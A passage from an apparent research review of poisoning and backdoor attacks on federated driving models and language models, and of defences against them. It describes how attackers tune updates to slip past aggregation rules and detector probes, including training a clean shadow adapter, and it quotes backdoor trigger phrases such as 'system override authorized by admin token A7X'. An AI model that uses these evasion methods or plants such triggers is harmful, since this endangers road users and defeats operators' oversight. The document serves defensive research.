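The reflection paper also describes latency attacks, which slow a model down by making its output longer or adding computation. The model's answer might be correct but arrive too late. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second delay. An attacker has little scope to lengthen an image classifier's output, because the classifier always returns one of a fixed set of answers.

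*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack triggered by a physical object, such as a sign. The car's own camera records the object, so the attacker doesn't need access to the car during the attack. The survey also reports that backdoors generalise better when the trigger doesn't depend on a particular kind of data. For a fleet that drives in both snow and desert, a sign that looks the same in both places would therefore make a better trigger than one that blends into only one of them.

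### What carries over to a federated driving language model?

The two lines of research make a federated backdoor plausible, but they don't show how many malicious cars it would take. In a fleet of a million cars with equal amounts of data, 2.5% of the clips equals all the clips from 25,000 cars, which is 25 times the ceiling Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. That share was enough in the graffiti experiment, but a smaller one might also work. An attacker could also reach 2.5% without breaking into any cars by corrupting an outside labelling model.

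The networks in the road tests are much smaller than Alpamayo 1.5. One of them, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many. Liu and Papadimitratos conclude that transformers, the family that includes language models, need stronger defences than older image networks, but their results only weakly support this. When model updates were combined by plain averaging, the attack's mean success rate across the three tasks was 41.6% with DeiT-Tiny, a transformer, and 41.8% with ResNet-18, which is not a transformer. One of the results behind these means also looks like a copying error, because ResNet-18's figures for friction match DeiT-Tiny's for material to two decimal places on all three measures.

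DEFEND in its current form would not work if cars trained LoRA adapters elsewhere in the model, because its server looks for changes in the weights that feed the output neurons, and this training leaves those weights unchanged. Liu and Papadimitratos say that FedTrident extends readily to other driving tasks in which the network chooses from a fixed set of labels. But a driving language model that writes sentences or outputs a path has an output neuron for each of many thousands of tokens, rather than for each of a few labels, and an attacker could express "keep going" through many combinations of those tokens.

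Free-form output also makes an attack harder to measure. In the road tests, the researchers could count how often the model classified water as dry, but an explanation in words can be partly wrong, or it can be right while the planned path is wrong. The approach of Garg and colleagues is better suited to models that output a path, because a server can measure the distance between the predicted path and the correct one. The approach would still miss a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test images.

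The step from a wrong answer to a wrong manoeuvre remains the least certain. FedTrident includes a score that penalises a mistake by

d = (e/2)^|i − j|

where e is about 2.718, and i and j are the positions of the true and predicted classes on a scale from safe to hazardous. Classifying ice as dry, five steps away, counts about 4.6 times as much as a correct answer in the score's denominator, while classifying a wet road as dry counts about 1.4 times. But the formula uses only the distance between the classes, so mistaking a dry road for ice carries the same penalty as mistaking ice for a dry road. The first mistake slows traffic down, and the second can cause a crash.

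The harm also depends on how the rest of the car uses the model's classification. If the tyres' friction coefficient is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, braking from 80 kilometres an hour takes about 36 metres on the dry road and 63 on the wet one. A planner that relied on a wet road being classified as dry could leave about 27 metres too little room to stop, while one that also measured wheel slip might correct the estimate in time.

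A car that travels at 50 kilometres an hour and makes a decision every 250 milliseconds also makes about 14 decisions over the last 50 metres before a trigger. If a backdoor worked 90% of the time and each decision were independent, it would have a 23% chance of working all 14 times. A planner that brakes after one warning would then usually stop, but one that waits for several warnings in a row might not. Successive camera images are very similar, though, so a backdoor that works on one will probably work on the next.

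## Can poisoned updates be filtered out by their numbers?

A server can't see the clips behind an update, but it can compare the numbers in different updates. This works if malicious updates differ from honest ones in size, position or direction. Plain averaging doesn't make this comparison, and *GuardFed* (2025) cites the result that no fixed weighted sum of updates can withstand even one malicious client. The evidence below comes from image classifiers and language models, not vehicles. The traffic-light and road-surface tests gave mixed results for several of the same rules.

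### How the rules work

Suppose n clients send updates Δ_1 to Δ_n, and f of the clients are malicious. The length of an update, written ‖Δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit M and leaves its direction unchanged:

Δ_i → Δ_i / max(1, ‖Δ_i‖ / M)

The server then averages as usual. Together, the malicious clients can contribute at most fM/n to the average, which defeats model replacement, an attack that relies on greatly enlarged updates. However, a malicious update shorter than M still passes unchanged.

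The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. The median takes the middle value that the clients sent for that weight. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a share β at each end and averages the rest:

TM = 1/((1 − 2β)n) Σ x_(i), for i from βn + 1 to n − βn

Here x_(i) is the i-th smallest value.

Krum compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

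s(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_k‖², over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δ_i

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the others. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

FLTrust requires a small, clean dataset on the server. The server trains on it to produce its own update, Δ_0, and gives each client a trust score:

t_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_0))

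The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of Δ_0 and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

Δ = (1 / Σ t_i) Σ t_i (‖Δ_0‖ / ‖Δ_i‖) Δ_i

FLAME combines several of these ideas. It groups the updates by direction, keeps the majority group, clips those updates to the median length, and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

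*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, lists the limit each rule assumes on f, the number of malicious cars among the n in a round. Norm clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME assume 2f + 1 < n, so at most four malicious cars in a round of ten. Krum and Multi-Krum assume 2f + 2 < n, or at most three. FLTrust has no such limit because it relies on the server's data instead of an honest majority. Krum also needs a value for f, and the trimmed mean needs a value for its trimming parameter β, so the operator has to guess how many attackers to expect.

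### One weight, five cars

Suppose four honest cars send updates that would change one weight by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows the result for three possible values from a fifth car.

| Rule | −8, malicious | 4.0, honest | 0.8, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | −0.76 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Norm clipping, limit 1.5 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, one value cut at each end | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

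The −8 reverses the sign of the plain average but has little effect on the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. With f = 1, Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gives 0.02 for 1.0 and for 1.1 but about 160 for −8.

Now suppose the fifth car is honest and sends 4.0 because it is the only one driving in snow. Clipping keeps part of its value, but trimming discards all of it, even though this is the change the fleet most needed to learn from.

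A malicious value of 0.8 looks ordinary. The trimmed mean drops it along with the honest 1.2 and gives 1.0, while the four honest cars alone would average 1.05. The attacker has shifted the result by only 0.05, but it can do the same to every weight in every round, and no one could detect this from the numbers.

With LoRA, the choice of rule also affects the size of the release. Krum returns a single car's adapter, so the release is small. The median of the products BA generally can't be written as a small adapter, so the server would have to approximate it or send out the full 4.3 gigabytes from the earlier example. If all cars share a fixed A, the server can take the median of their B matrices and the release stays small.

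### Which rule does best?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two small image classifiers. Eight are meant to lower accuracy in general, and seven are meant to cause an error the attacker chooses, mostly through a backdoor. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first three columns show accuracy, where higher is better, and the last shows the success rate for the chosen error, where lower is better.

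| Rule | Accuracy, IID, several steps | Accuracy, non-IID, several steps | Accuracy, non-IID, one step | Chosen error, non-IID, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.5% | 56.8% | 51.1% | 55.8% |
| Norm clipping | 64.9% | 67.6% | 63.5% | 58.3% |
| Median | 71.7% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 59.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 64.1% | 64.3% | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Krum | 73.7% | 57.5% | 43.9% | 10.5% |
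| Multi-Krum | 73.6% | 71.5% | 46.0% | 8.2% |
| FLTrust | 72.7% | 70.8% | 69.3% | 45.1% |
| FLAME | 75.3% | 68.0% | 51.7% | 20.3% |

The median protected accuracy but did nothing to stop errors chosen by the attacker. Krum blocked most of those errors but greatly reduced accuracy on non-IID data. Multi-Krum did well on both when clients took several training steps before sending each update, as cars would. When clients took only one step, its accuracy fell below that of plain averaging.

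The ranking of the defences also changed with the images. On handwritten digits, with non-IID data and several steps, attacks aiming for a chosen error succeeded 54.6% of the time under Multi-Krum and 13.8% under FLTrust. On photographs, Multi-Krum had done better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

FLTrust preserved accuracy best, averaging 92.0% on digits. When the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 48%, its accuracy fell by about 1%, compared with 35% for Krum and 20% for FLAME. But the server in these tests held clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. To match that, a carmaker would need clean clips from every climate and country where its cars train. If the server had no clips of snow, the snow car's update might be at right angles to Δ_0 and get a trust score of zero.

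Computing time is a smaller problem for most of these rules. The simple statistical rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging, which is very fast. For a hundred cars with 34-megabyte adapters, Krum has to compare 4,950 pairs of updates, or about 83 billion pairs of numbers. A data-centre GPU should be able to do this in seconds.

### Honest variety gives attackers room

A server that widens its limits to accept the honest 4.0 must also accept a malicious 4.0. An attack called Min-Max exploits this by making the malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping it no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The malicious update can therefore deviate further when the honest cars' updates differ more.

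In the benchmark's tests on digits with several local steps, the average accuracy across defences under the Min-Max attack was 91.4% with IID data and 35.2% with non-IID data. On photographs, the difference was only about two points. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) also finds that non-IID data help attackers who adapt to the defence.

One proposed remedy, bucketing, averages updates in small random groups before applying a rule such as Krum, so that an unusual honest update stands out less. In the benchmark, it did worse than Krum alone, with 44.7% accuracy on non-IID photographs after several steps. Averaging also lets one poisoned update spoil its whole group. If a server puts 20 cars into groups of two, four malicious cars can spoil four of the ten groups, one more than Krum tolerates.

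A carmaker could instead compare snow cars only with other snow cars. The honest update of 4.0 might then look normal, but each group would be much smaller. An attacker would need six hijacked cars for a majority in a group of ten, and could choose the region where cars are easiest to hijack.

Tests of filtering seldom measure its effect on cars with unusual data. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 defence papers and found that only 4% reported results for individual clients. About half used IID data, in which every client's data follows the same distribution. Most of these tests could therefore miss a filter that makes the model worse in snow while raising its average accuracy.

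### Attackers who know the rule

About 40% of those papers tested only simple attacks, such as random noise or swapped labels. Khan and colleagues argue that researchers should test a defence against attacks designed to defeat it, and they count this among the most important parts of testing.

An attacker who knows that the server uses a median can calculate how far to shift the malicious values. In a round of 20 cars, four of them malicious, the attacker needs seven honest cars whose values lie even further in the desired direction, because those seven and the four malicious cars make a majority of 11. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, seven of the 16 should lie more than about 0.16 standard deviations beyond the mean on that side. The attacker therefore sets the malicious values at that point, where they are closer to the mean than about seven-eighths of the honest values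 are.

This attack, called A Little Is Enough, reduced average accuracy on IID digits to 53.1% in the benchmark's runs with several steps, but it barely affected accuracy on the photographs. Zhang and colleagues say the calculated distance was too small for the photographs and needed manual tuning.

Attackers can get around other rules too. A malicious client can evade norm clipping by repeatedly shrinking its update during training so that it never exceeds the limit. The Fang attack targets Krum by running the rule on candidate updates until it finds one that Krum would select. This took 97 times as long as normal training in the benchmark, but an attacker could run it on a more powerful computer than the car's.

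Rules that rely on past behaviour can fail in the same way as reputation scores. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) notes that attackers can get around one such rule by alternating between honest and malicious updates.

Adding noise on the client doesn't prevent poisoning. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes attacks on systems in which each client adds noise to protect its privacy. The attacks used malicious updates designed to stay within the limits of several robust aggregation rules, and they either kept the model from converging or significantly reduced its accuracy.

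### A filter trained on known attacks

All of these rules except FLTrust compare updates only with one another. *Safe-FedLLM* instead trains a detector, called a probe, on updates already labelled honest or malicious. Its experiments used much the same 100-round set-up as those of Ye and colleagues, in which malicious clients train a chatbot to comply with harmful requests.

The attack made Llama-3.1-8B much less safe. When honest clients used LMSYS-Chat, the share of answers that MD-Judge, an automated judge, rated safe fell from 75.8% with no malicious clients to 20.8% when 20% of clients were malicious. The helpfulness score rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.2 out of ten. With WildChat, safe answers fell from 53.9% to 10.6%, and helpfulness fell from 4.2 to 3.8.

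The next table shows the percentage of safe answers when 30% of clients were malicious and trained on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The DnC rule finds the direction in which the updates vary most and drops the updates furthest out along it. The last three rows are variants of Safe-FedLLM.

| Defence | Llama, LMSYS-Chat | Llama, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
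| No malicious clients | 75.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Plain averaging | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.4 | 6.0 | 43.5 | 43.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| FLAME | 18.5 | 6.0 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Check at every step | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Check of the final update | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
| Check of a shadow adapter | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

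On Llama, the probe almost cancelled the attack's effect, while the older rules barely helped. On Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, DnC beat two of the three variants, and only the shadow adapter restored the original level of safety.

The comparison puts the older rules at a disadvantage because the server received only three updates per round. With f = 1, Krum would sum distances to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours, so it would have nothing to compare. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Multi-Krum would perform on a language model with 50 clients per round.

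### How the probe works

Before the real training begins, the team simulates ten rounds in which half the clients are malicious, and labels the resulting updates. From each one, the probe takes only the changes to the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer, joins them into one long list and rescales the list to length 1. Calling this list x, the probe computes

s = σ(aᵀx + c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

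This is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in x by a learned weight from the list a, adds the products and a constant c, and turns the total into a probability. Safe-FedLLM counts an update as malicious if s is at least 0.8.

Labels may explain why the probe succeeded where Ye and colleagues found no separate group of malicious updates. Clustering without labels picks up the largest differences, which may be the topic or style of the answers. With labels, the probe can learn the smaller difference between malicious and benign updates.

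The three variants use the probe's classifications to set each client's weight in the average. The first checks the update after each of ten local training steps and uses the proportion classified as honest, giving older rounds less weight. The second checks the final update and averages the results over the rounds the client took part in. The third has the client train a second adapter, the shadow, which is used only for checking and never enters the shared model. If a share ρ of the shadow's steps looks malicious, the client's weight is (1 − ρ)^7, so one suspicious step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and three cut it to 0.08. If the average weight in a round falls below 0.2, the server discards the round and keeps the previous model.

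The probe has several limits, some of which the Safe-FedLLM team acknowledge:

- The maker needs labelled examples of the attack. The team took them from the same datasets as the test attacks, leaving out the samples used in testing. A carmaker has no examples of a backdoor that it doesn't yet know about.
- All clients have to start from the same random LoRA values that the team used to train the probe.
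- A probe trained for one base model may not work on another, so the maker might have to retrain it for each new model.
- The updates change as the shared model learns, and the probe becomes less precise. The two variants without a shadow therefore fix each client's weight after round 20.

Because the weights are fixed, a client that behaves honestly for the first 20 rounds keeps its good weight for the other 80, even if it then sends poisoned updates. The method also suits a small group better than a fleet. If the server draws 10 cars per round from 10,000, at most 200 cars, or 2%, have any record after 20 rounds.

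### What if the client lies?

The shadow adapter gave the best results, but the client trains it, and the method doesn't ensure that the shadow and the real adapter are trained on the same data. A malicious client could train the shadow on clean data and the real adapter on poisoned data. The shadow would pass the probe, and the server would average the poisoned update at full weight.

This variant therefore protects against clients that run the approved program on false data, as those in the tests did, but not against clients that have replaced the program. Remote attestation could help by showing that the same approved program trained both adapters on the same clips, unless the attacker has compromised the car's hardware. The shadow also doubled GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes, and few cars have that much.

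The check at every step has a similar weakness if the server relies on the client's report of the earlier steps. An attacker could report nine harmless steps and a malicious tenth, and the attacker's weight for the round would still be about 0.9.

The check of the final update is harder to evade because it examines something the server will use. But it reads only part of the first of Llama's 32 layers, and that whole layer holds about 3% of the adapter. An attacker who can write its own update might send a clean first layer and put the poison in the other 31. The server would also still need norm clipping, because the probe rescales the list to length 1, so enlarging an update doesn't change its score. The team did not test an attacker who knew how the probe works.

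*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, from October 2026, proposes a filter that checks for inconsistencies within groups of LoRA updates instead of only comparing them in pairs. It also uses earlier versions of the model as a reference. The simulated attackers keep their adapters close to the version the server sent out, which is more realistic than sending an obvious outlier. In tests with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on sorting texts by topic, accuracy was only 1.21% higher than with existing defences. This task is also far simpler than planning a path.

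### False alarms when attackers are rare

A filter that works when 20% of clients are malicious may be nearly useless when 0.1% are. In the Llama test with LMSYS-Chat and 20% malicious clients, the check of the final update caught every malicious update but also flagged 13% of the honest ones. If 0.1% of a fleet's cars were malicious, 100,000 updates would include 100 malicious ones. At the same rates, the check would flag all 100 along with about 13,000 honest updates, so only about one in 130 flagged updates would be malicious.

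The shadow adapter produced no false alarms in that test, but the reported percentages suggest the test included only 46 honest updates. With so few, an adapter with a real false-alarm rate of about 6% could still produce none. In each experiment, the honest clients all drew their data from a single chat dataset, so the test had no equivalent of the lone car in snow.

When attackers are rare, plain averaging may hold up well enough against attacks meant to lower a model's overall accuracy. Khan and colleagues simulated training a small next-word predictor on posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, with 50 clients per round. With a realistically low share of malicious clients, such an attack had no effect under plain averaging, but this result does not cover backdoors.

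Norm clipping is probably the most sensible of these rules for ordinary rounds, because it limits every car's influence without discarding any car's update. It would not be enough if someone exploited a flaw in a model line that makes up 30% of the fleet. The operator could then switch to Multi-Krum or FLAME and accept the loss of some rare honest data, but would have to notice the attack first, and could not detect it from updates like the 0.8.

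## Can an update be judged by how the model then behaves?

A server can also add an update to a copy of the model, run the copy on test cases and see what changes. An update made of ordinary-looking numbers, such as the 0.8 in the five-car example, may still make the model drive worse, and this test measures the effect directly. The simplest version compares the model's error before and after:

s_i = L(w) − L(w + Δ_i)

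An update's score is L(w) − L(w + Δ_i), where L(w) is the current model's error on the test cases and L(w + Δ_i) is its error with client i's update added. An update that lowers the error from 2.00 to 1.98 scores +0.02. If an update raises the error from 2.00 to 2.30, it scores −0.30, and the server can leave that update out of the average.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) tested a rule similar to Loss Defence in the path-prediction experiment. The rule fully cancelled an attack designed against the trimmed mean when combined with that method, but it failed when combined with Krum, where an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate from 14% to 58%. *FedVal* points out that the rule, like Krum, needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. *FLShield* (2023) notes that servers often have no clean test data. A carmaker is better placed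 because its development cars can record such data.

### Updates that corrupt only distant predictions

*FedWM-Guard*, by Liu and Papadimitratos, who also designed DEFEND, applies the idea to driving, but it protects a world model rather than a language model. The three-page conference poster includes a plan for testing the method but no results.

In a car with a world model, the planner considers several actions, such as braking, holding speed or changing lanes. For each one, the world model predicts the next few seconds step by step, building each prediction on the last. The planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, carries out only its first step, and starts again with new sensor data.

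Small prediction errors can grow with each step. In an attack that Liu and Papadimitratos call imagination poisoning, a malicious update exploits this by keeping short predictions accurate while corrupting longer ones. Suppose two models both misplace a pedestrian by 5 centimetres after half a second. If the error then grows by 10% every half second in one model and by 50% in the other, the first is off by about 10 centimetres after four seconds and the second by about 85. Both models would score the same on a test that covered only the first half second.

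The corruption could affect every scene, or only those with a trigger such as a certain route or object. Several malicious cars could split the corruption across updates that each look harmless. They could also send their updates late, when the server has to tolerate larger differences.

### The four checks in FedWM-Guard

In the first check, the server verifies each update's signature and freshness, which stops forged and replayed updates. It also clips each layer separately and caps the weight that any one car can have in the average.

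For the second check, the server adds each remaining update to its own copy of the model and runs the copy on hidden test scenes, or canaries. Each scene fixes both what the car has seen and what it does next, so any difference between two copies' predictions comes from the updates. The server takes four measurements:

- **Short-horizon error (L):** how wrong the predictions are over the first moments.
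- **Long-horizon deviation (D):** how far the later predictions drift from those of a trusted model or group of models.
- **Safety-margin violation (S):** how badly the predicted future breaks rules on safe distances.
- **Disagreement (U):** how much the predictions of several models differ from one another.

It combines them into one score:

V_i = a₁L + a₂D + a₃S + a₄U

The weights a₁ to a₄ can come from logistic regression on updates labelled honest or poisoned, the technique behind the Safe-FedLLM probe. The poisoned examples are synthetic, so a new kind of attack might not raise the score as expected. The server rejects updates above a threshold, which the operator sets to limit how many honest updates it rejects. The rest count in the average in proportion to

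q_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_0)) exp(−V_i / T)

Δ_0 is a trusted reference update, as in FLTrust, and T controls how quickly the weight falls as the score rises. With T = 1, an update with a cosine of 0.6 and a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.36, and one with a cosine of 0.7 and a score of 3 gets 0.03. As with FLTrust, the cosine could still exclude the update from the lone car in snow, however well the model behaves with it. The server also runs the combined model on the hidden scenes before accepting the round, to detect a harmful change that several cars have split across their updates.

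The third check takes place on the road. A few seconds after making a prediction, the car reruns it with the same model version and the actions it actually took, then compares the result with what its sensors observed. A lasting mismatch raises an alarm. Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge that the car can't check predictions for actions it didn't take. If a poisoned model wrongly predicts that changing lanes will cause a crash, the car stays in its lane and the error goes undetected. The comparison may also come too late for the first car that encounters a trigger, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 56 metres before it can fully check a four-second prediction.

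If the risk stays high, a fallback controller restricts what the planner can do. This fourth check uses the car's own motion, rules on safe distances, and cautious estimates of where obstacles are. Those estimates come from a separate perception system, so a poisoned world model can't hide a pedestrian from the controller.

The server also uses results from the last two checks in the second. When several cars in a region raise the same alarm, the server verifies it, adds an equivalent scene to the hidden set, and re-examines the updates from the rounds involved.

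The planned experiments use the CARLA simulator and an attacker who knows the scoring formulas. They will measure how many poisoned updates the server catches at false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. These rates are demanding for a screening test, but if only 0.1% of cars were malicious, even at the 1% rate the server would flag about ten honest updates for each malicious one.

### Behaviour tests in language-model training

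Most of the recent screens for federated language models still examine weights. *Safe-FedLLM* checks changes in LoRA matrices, and *Safe-FCL* (2026) tracks how those changes accumulate during a task. *FedLNS* checks the layers that rescale signals inside the network, comparing each client's changes to those layers with a record of earlier changes.

The largest trials of behaviour tests have been in training runs that anyone on the internet could join. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. A validator scores a participant's update by measuring the model's error on a sample of text before and after the update is added. The scores varied too much to compare between rounds, so the validator ranks the participants it tests in each round and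 keeps a running rating. The system averages only the updates from the 15 participants with the best overall scores.

Gauntlet also checks whether participants did their own training. Each one has to train on an assigned portion of text, and its update should reduce the model's error more on that text than on other text. If it doesn't, the participant may have copied someone else's update. A carmaker couldn't use this check, because its server doesn't have the cars' recordings.

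In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) scaled the method up to train a model with 72 billion parameters that performs about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. This shows that screening by behaviour can work alongside useful training at a large scale, but not that it keeps out backdoors. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge in the Gauntlet paper that some malicious behaviour may go undetected.

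Gauntlet's validators could test only five participants per round. That may be enough when participants return round after round to earn money, because a bad rating costs them income. In a large fleet, the server would select each car so rarely that its rating would be out of date by the time the car was selected again.

Safety classifiers can also judge behaviour, though so far they mostly screen training data. In *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI* (2025), each client runs Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels a request and its answer as safe or unsafe, and drops the unsafe examples before training. *FedDetox* (2026) compresses the same classifier to fit on small devices and replaces unsafe answers with refusals. Without this cleaning, a model trained on contaminated data complied with 44.0% of unsafe prompts. A similar filter could remove clips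 in which a driver ran a red light. This would help clients that follow the protocol but have bad recordings, but a malicious client could switch the filter off. To screen that client, the server would have to run the classifier on the updated model's answers.

### Letting other clients do the testing

A server's test scenes may miss conditions that its cars meet every day. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) therefore has clients test the combined model on their own data. In each round, the server sends the new model and about 20 earlier ones to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client measures how the error rate for each class of image changed from one model to the next, and votes to reject the new model if the latest change differs too much from the earlier ones. The server discards the model if at least five of the ten clients vote to reject it.

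In tests on small photographs and handwritten characters, this test caught every poisoned model and rejected at most 3% of clean ones. A server running it alone on the photographs rejected between 11% and 19% of clean models. When the attacker first made sure the update passed the test on its own data, the clients missed at most 11% of attacks, and the server alone missed up to 33%.

The voting clients had no examples of the backdoor and detected it through its side effects on the error rates, which were probably large because the attacker replaced the whole model in a single round. A backdoor that builds up slowly would change the error rates less each round. Detection also depended on the length of the history, and with only ten earlier models the clients missed every attack on the handwriting model.

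Malicious clients can lie when they vote, and honest ones may not have the data to notice a problem. Suppose n clients vote, f of them are malicious, and a share ρ of the honest ones judge correctly. The number of objections q needed to reject a model must then satisfy

f + (1 − ρ)(n − f) < q ≤ ρ(n − f)

The left side is the number of voters who might wrongly object to a clean model, and the right side is the number of honest clients who would object to a poisoned one. With ten voters and ρ = 0.75, q can be 5 or 6 if two voters are malicious, but no value of q works if four are.

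For cars, ρ depends on the fault. If an update makes the model dangerous only in snow and one voter in ten drives in snow, ρ is about 0.1 and the vote fails to catch the fault even if every voter is honest. The server could poll only cars in snowy regions, but an attacker would then need to control fewer cars to win the vote.

Some designs have clients test individual updates instead of the combined model. *CrowdGuard* (2022) runs these tests inside protected hardware, which keeps one client from extracting another's private data, and examines signals in the network's inner layers as well as its answers. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client checks every update, and the clients accept those with more than half the votes. This would mean 10,000 checks in a round of 100 cars. *PoCQ* (2026) assigns each client only some of the updates and takes half as long as the fastest earlier method it was compared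 with. Each car would also have to download the adapters it tests, which are 34 megabytes each in the earlier example.

### What would the tests ask a driving language model?

Answers to questions about a scene are the easiest to score. The server could show the model a clip, ask whether the crossing is clear or which traffic light applies, and compare the answer with a label. However, a model may answer correctly and still plan a dangerous path.

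The server could compare the planned path with the one a human driver took, but a metre's error towards an empty lane would count the same as a metre's error towards a cyclist. Measuring the smallest gap between the path and other road users would distinguish these errors. The later seconds of the path need their own score, since an attacker could change only what comes after the first second, as in imagination poisoning.

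A third test is whether the model's stated reasons match its planned path. For example, the model might write that it is stopping for a pedestrian but plan to continue at 40 kilometres an hour. The server can detect this contradiction without a label, so it could run the test on any clip. Models that have not been tampered with presumably contradict themselves sometimes too, so the server should look for an increase over the current release. The test would miss a backdoor that changes both outputs consistently, such as one that makes the model write that an occupied crossing is clear and plan to drive across it.

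Testing the model on pairs of scenes would catch some of these cases. Its planned path should change when the server adds a pedestrian to a clip, but not when it adds a sticker to a stop sign. The server should also record how long each answer takes, because some attacks slow the model down.

### What would it cost?

The computing time is the number of clients times the number of scenes times the seconds per run. The illustrative figures below assume 100 clients per round, 1,000 scenes, 2 seconds for the model to write an explanation and a path, and a price of $3 per GPU-hour. In the simulated drives, the model makes four decisions a second for 20 seconds, so each scene takes 80 × 2 = 160 seconds of computing.

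| Test | GPU time per round | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Every update, recorded scenes | 56 hours | $167 |
| Every update, simulated drives | 4,444 hours | $13,333 |
| Combined model, recorded scenes | 33 minutes | $2 |
| Combined model, simulated drives | 44 hours | $133 |

A manufacturer could easily afford to test every update on recorded scenes, and the tests would take about half an hour on 100 GPUs. If the updates are LoRA adapters, the server can keep the base model loaded and swap only the adapters. Simulated drives for every update would cost $1.3 million over 100 rounds, so the server would probably run them only for updates that did badly on the recordings.

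Testing only the combined model takes far less computation, but combining the updates shrinks each car's change a hundredfold, and a failed test doesn't show which car was responsible. A slowly growing backdoor might also change too little in any one round to fail the test. Comparing the model with a release from several months earlier, as well as with the last one, would make such a change easier to see.

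### Can a test find a trigger nobody knows?

The main objection to judging updates by behaviour is that a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the words "Quartz ledger:" make a small language model agree with a user's wrong answer nearly every time, while its accuracy without them stays at about 88%. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows a theoretical limit by constructing backdoors that no efficient test can detect by querying the model alone.

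Hiding the scenes stops an attacker from tuning an update to pass those exact tests, but it doesn't catch a silent backdoor, which passes them without any tuning. An attacker who can see which updates the server accepts might also gradually work out what the hidden scenes contain, so the operator would have to keep replacing them.

Varying the scenes helps more, because a test may only need to resemble the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small language model that detects malicious prompts. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", cited a numbered internet standard and made the model label a malicious prompt as harmless. Lelle then added various phrases before malicious prompts and checked whether any changed the model's answers. Phrases that cited other RFCs exposed all 30 poisoned adapters. Lelle's two measures still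 detected 25 and 26 of the 30 when no test phrase mentioned an RFC, and the adapters they missed had weak backdoors.

The tests did much worse with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When no test phrase resembled it, one measure did not distinguish the poisoned adapters from a clean one, and the other clearly detected only two of the three. The study was small, with four clean adapters in the main comparison, and it tested finished adapters rather than federated updates. Still, it suggests that broad tests catch some unknown triggers and that an attacker can evade them by choosing an unusual one.

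Images may behave similarly. In the path-prediction experiment by Garg and colleagues, the colour of the trigger square made no difference, so a test with a blue square might have exposed a backdoor planted with a red one. A carmaker could add stickers, graffiti and odd signs to its test clips at little cost. If one test scene in 10,000 were close enough to the trigger, a set of 1,000 scenes would have about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 scenes. Testing that many would cost $5,000 per round at the illustrative prices above. The server would then have to pick out one failure among 30,000 results. If a model without a backdoor fails 1% of the scenes, there would be about 300 other failures, so the server should look for scenes that the previous release handled safely and the updated model doesn't.

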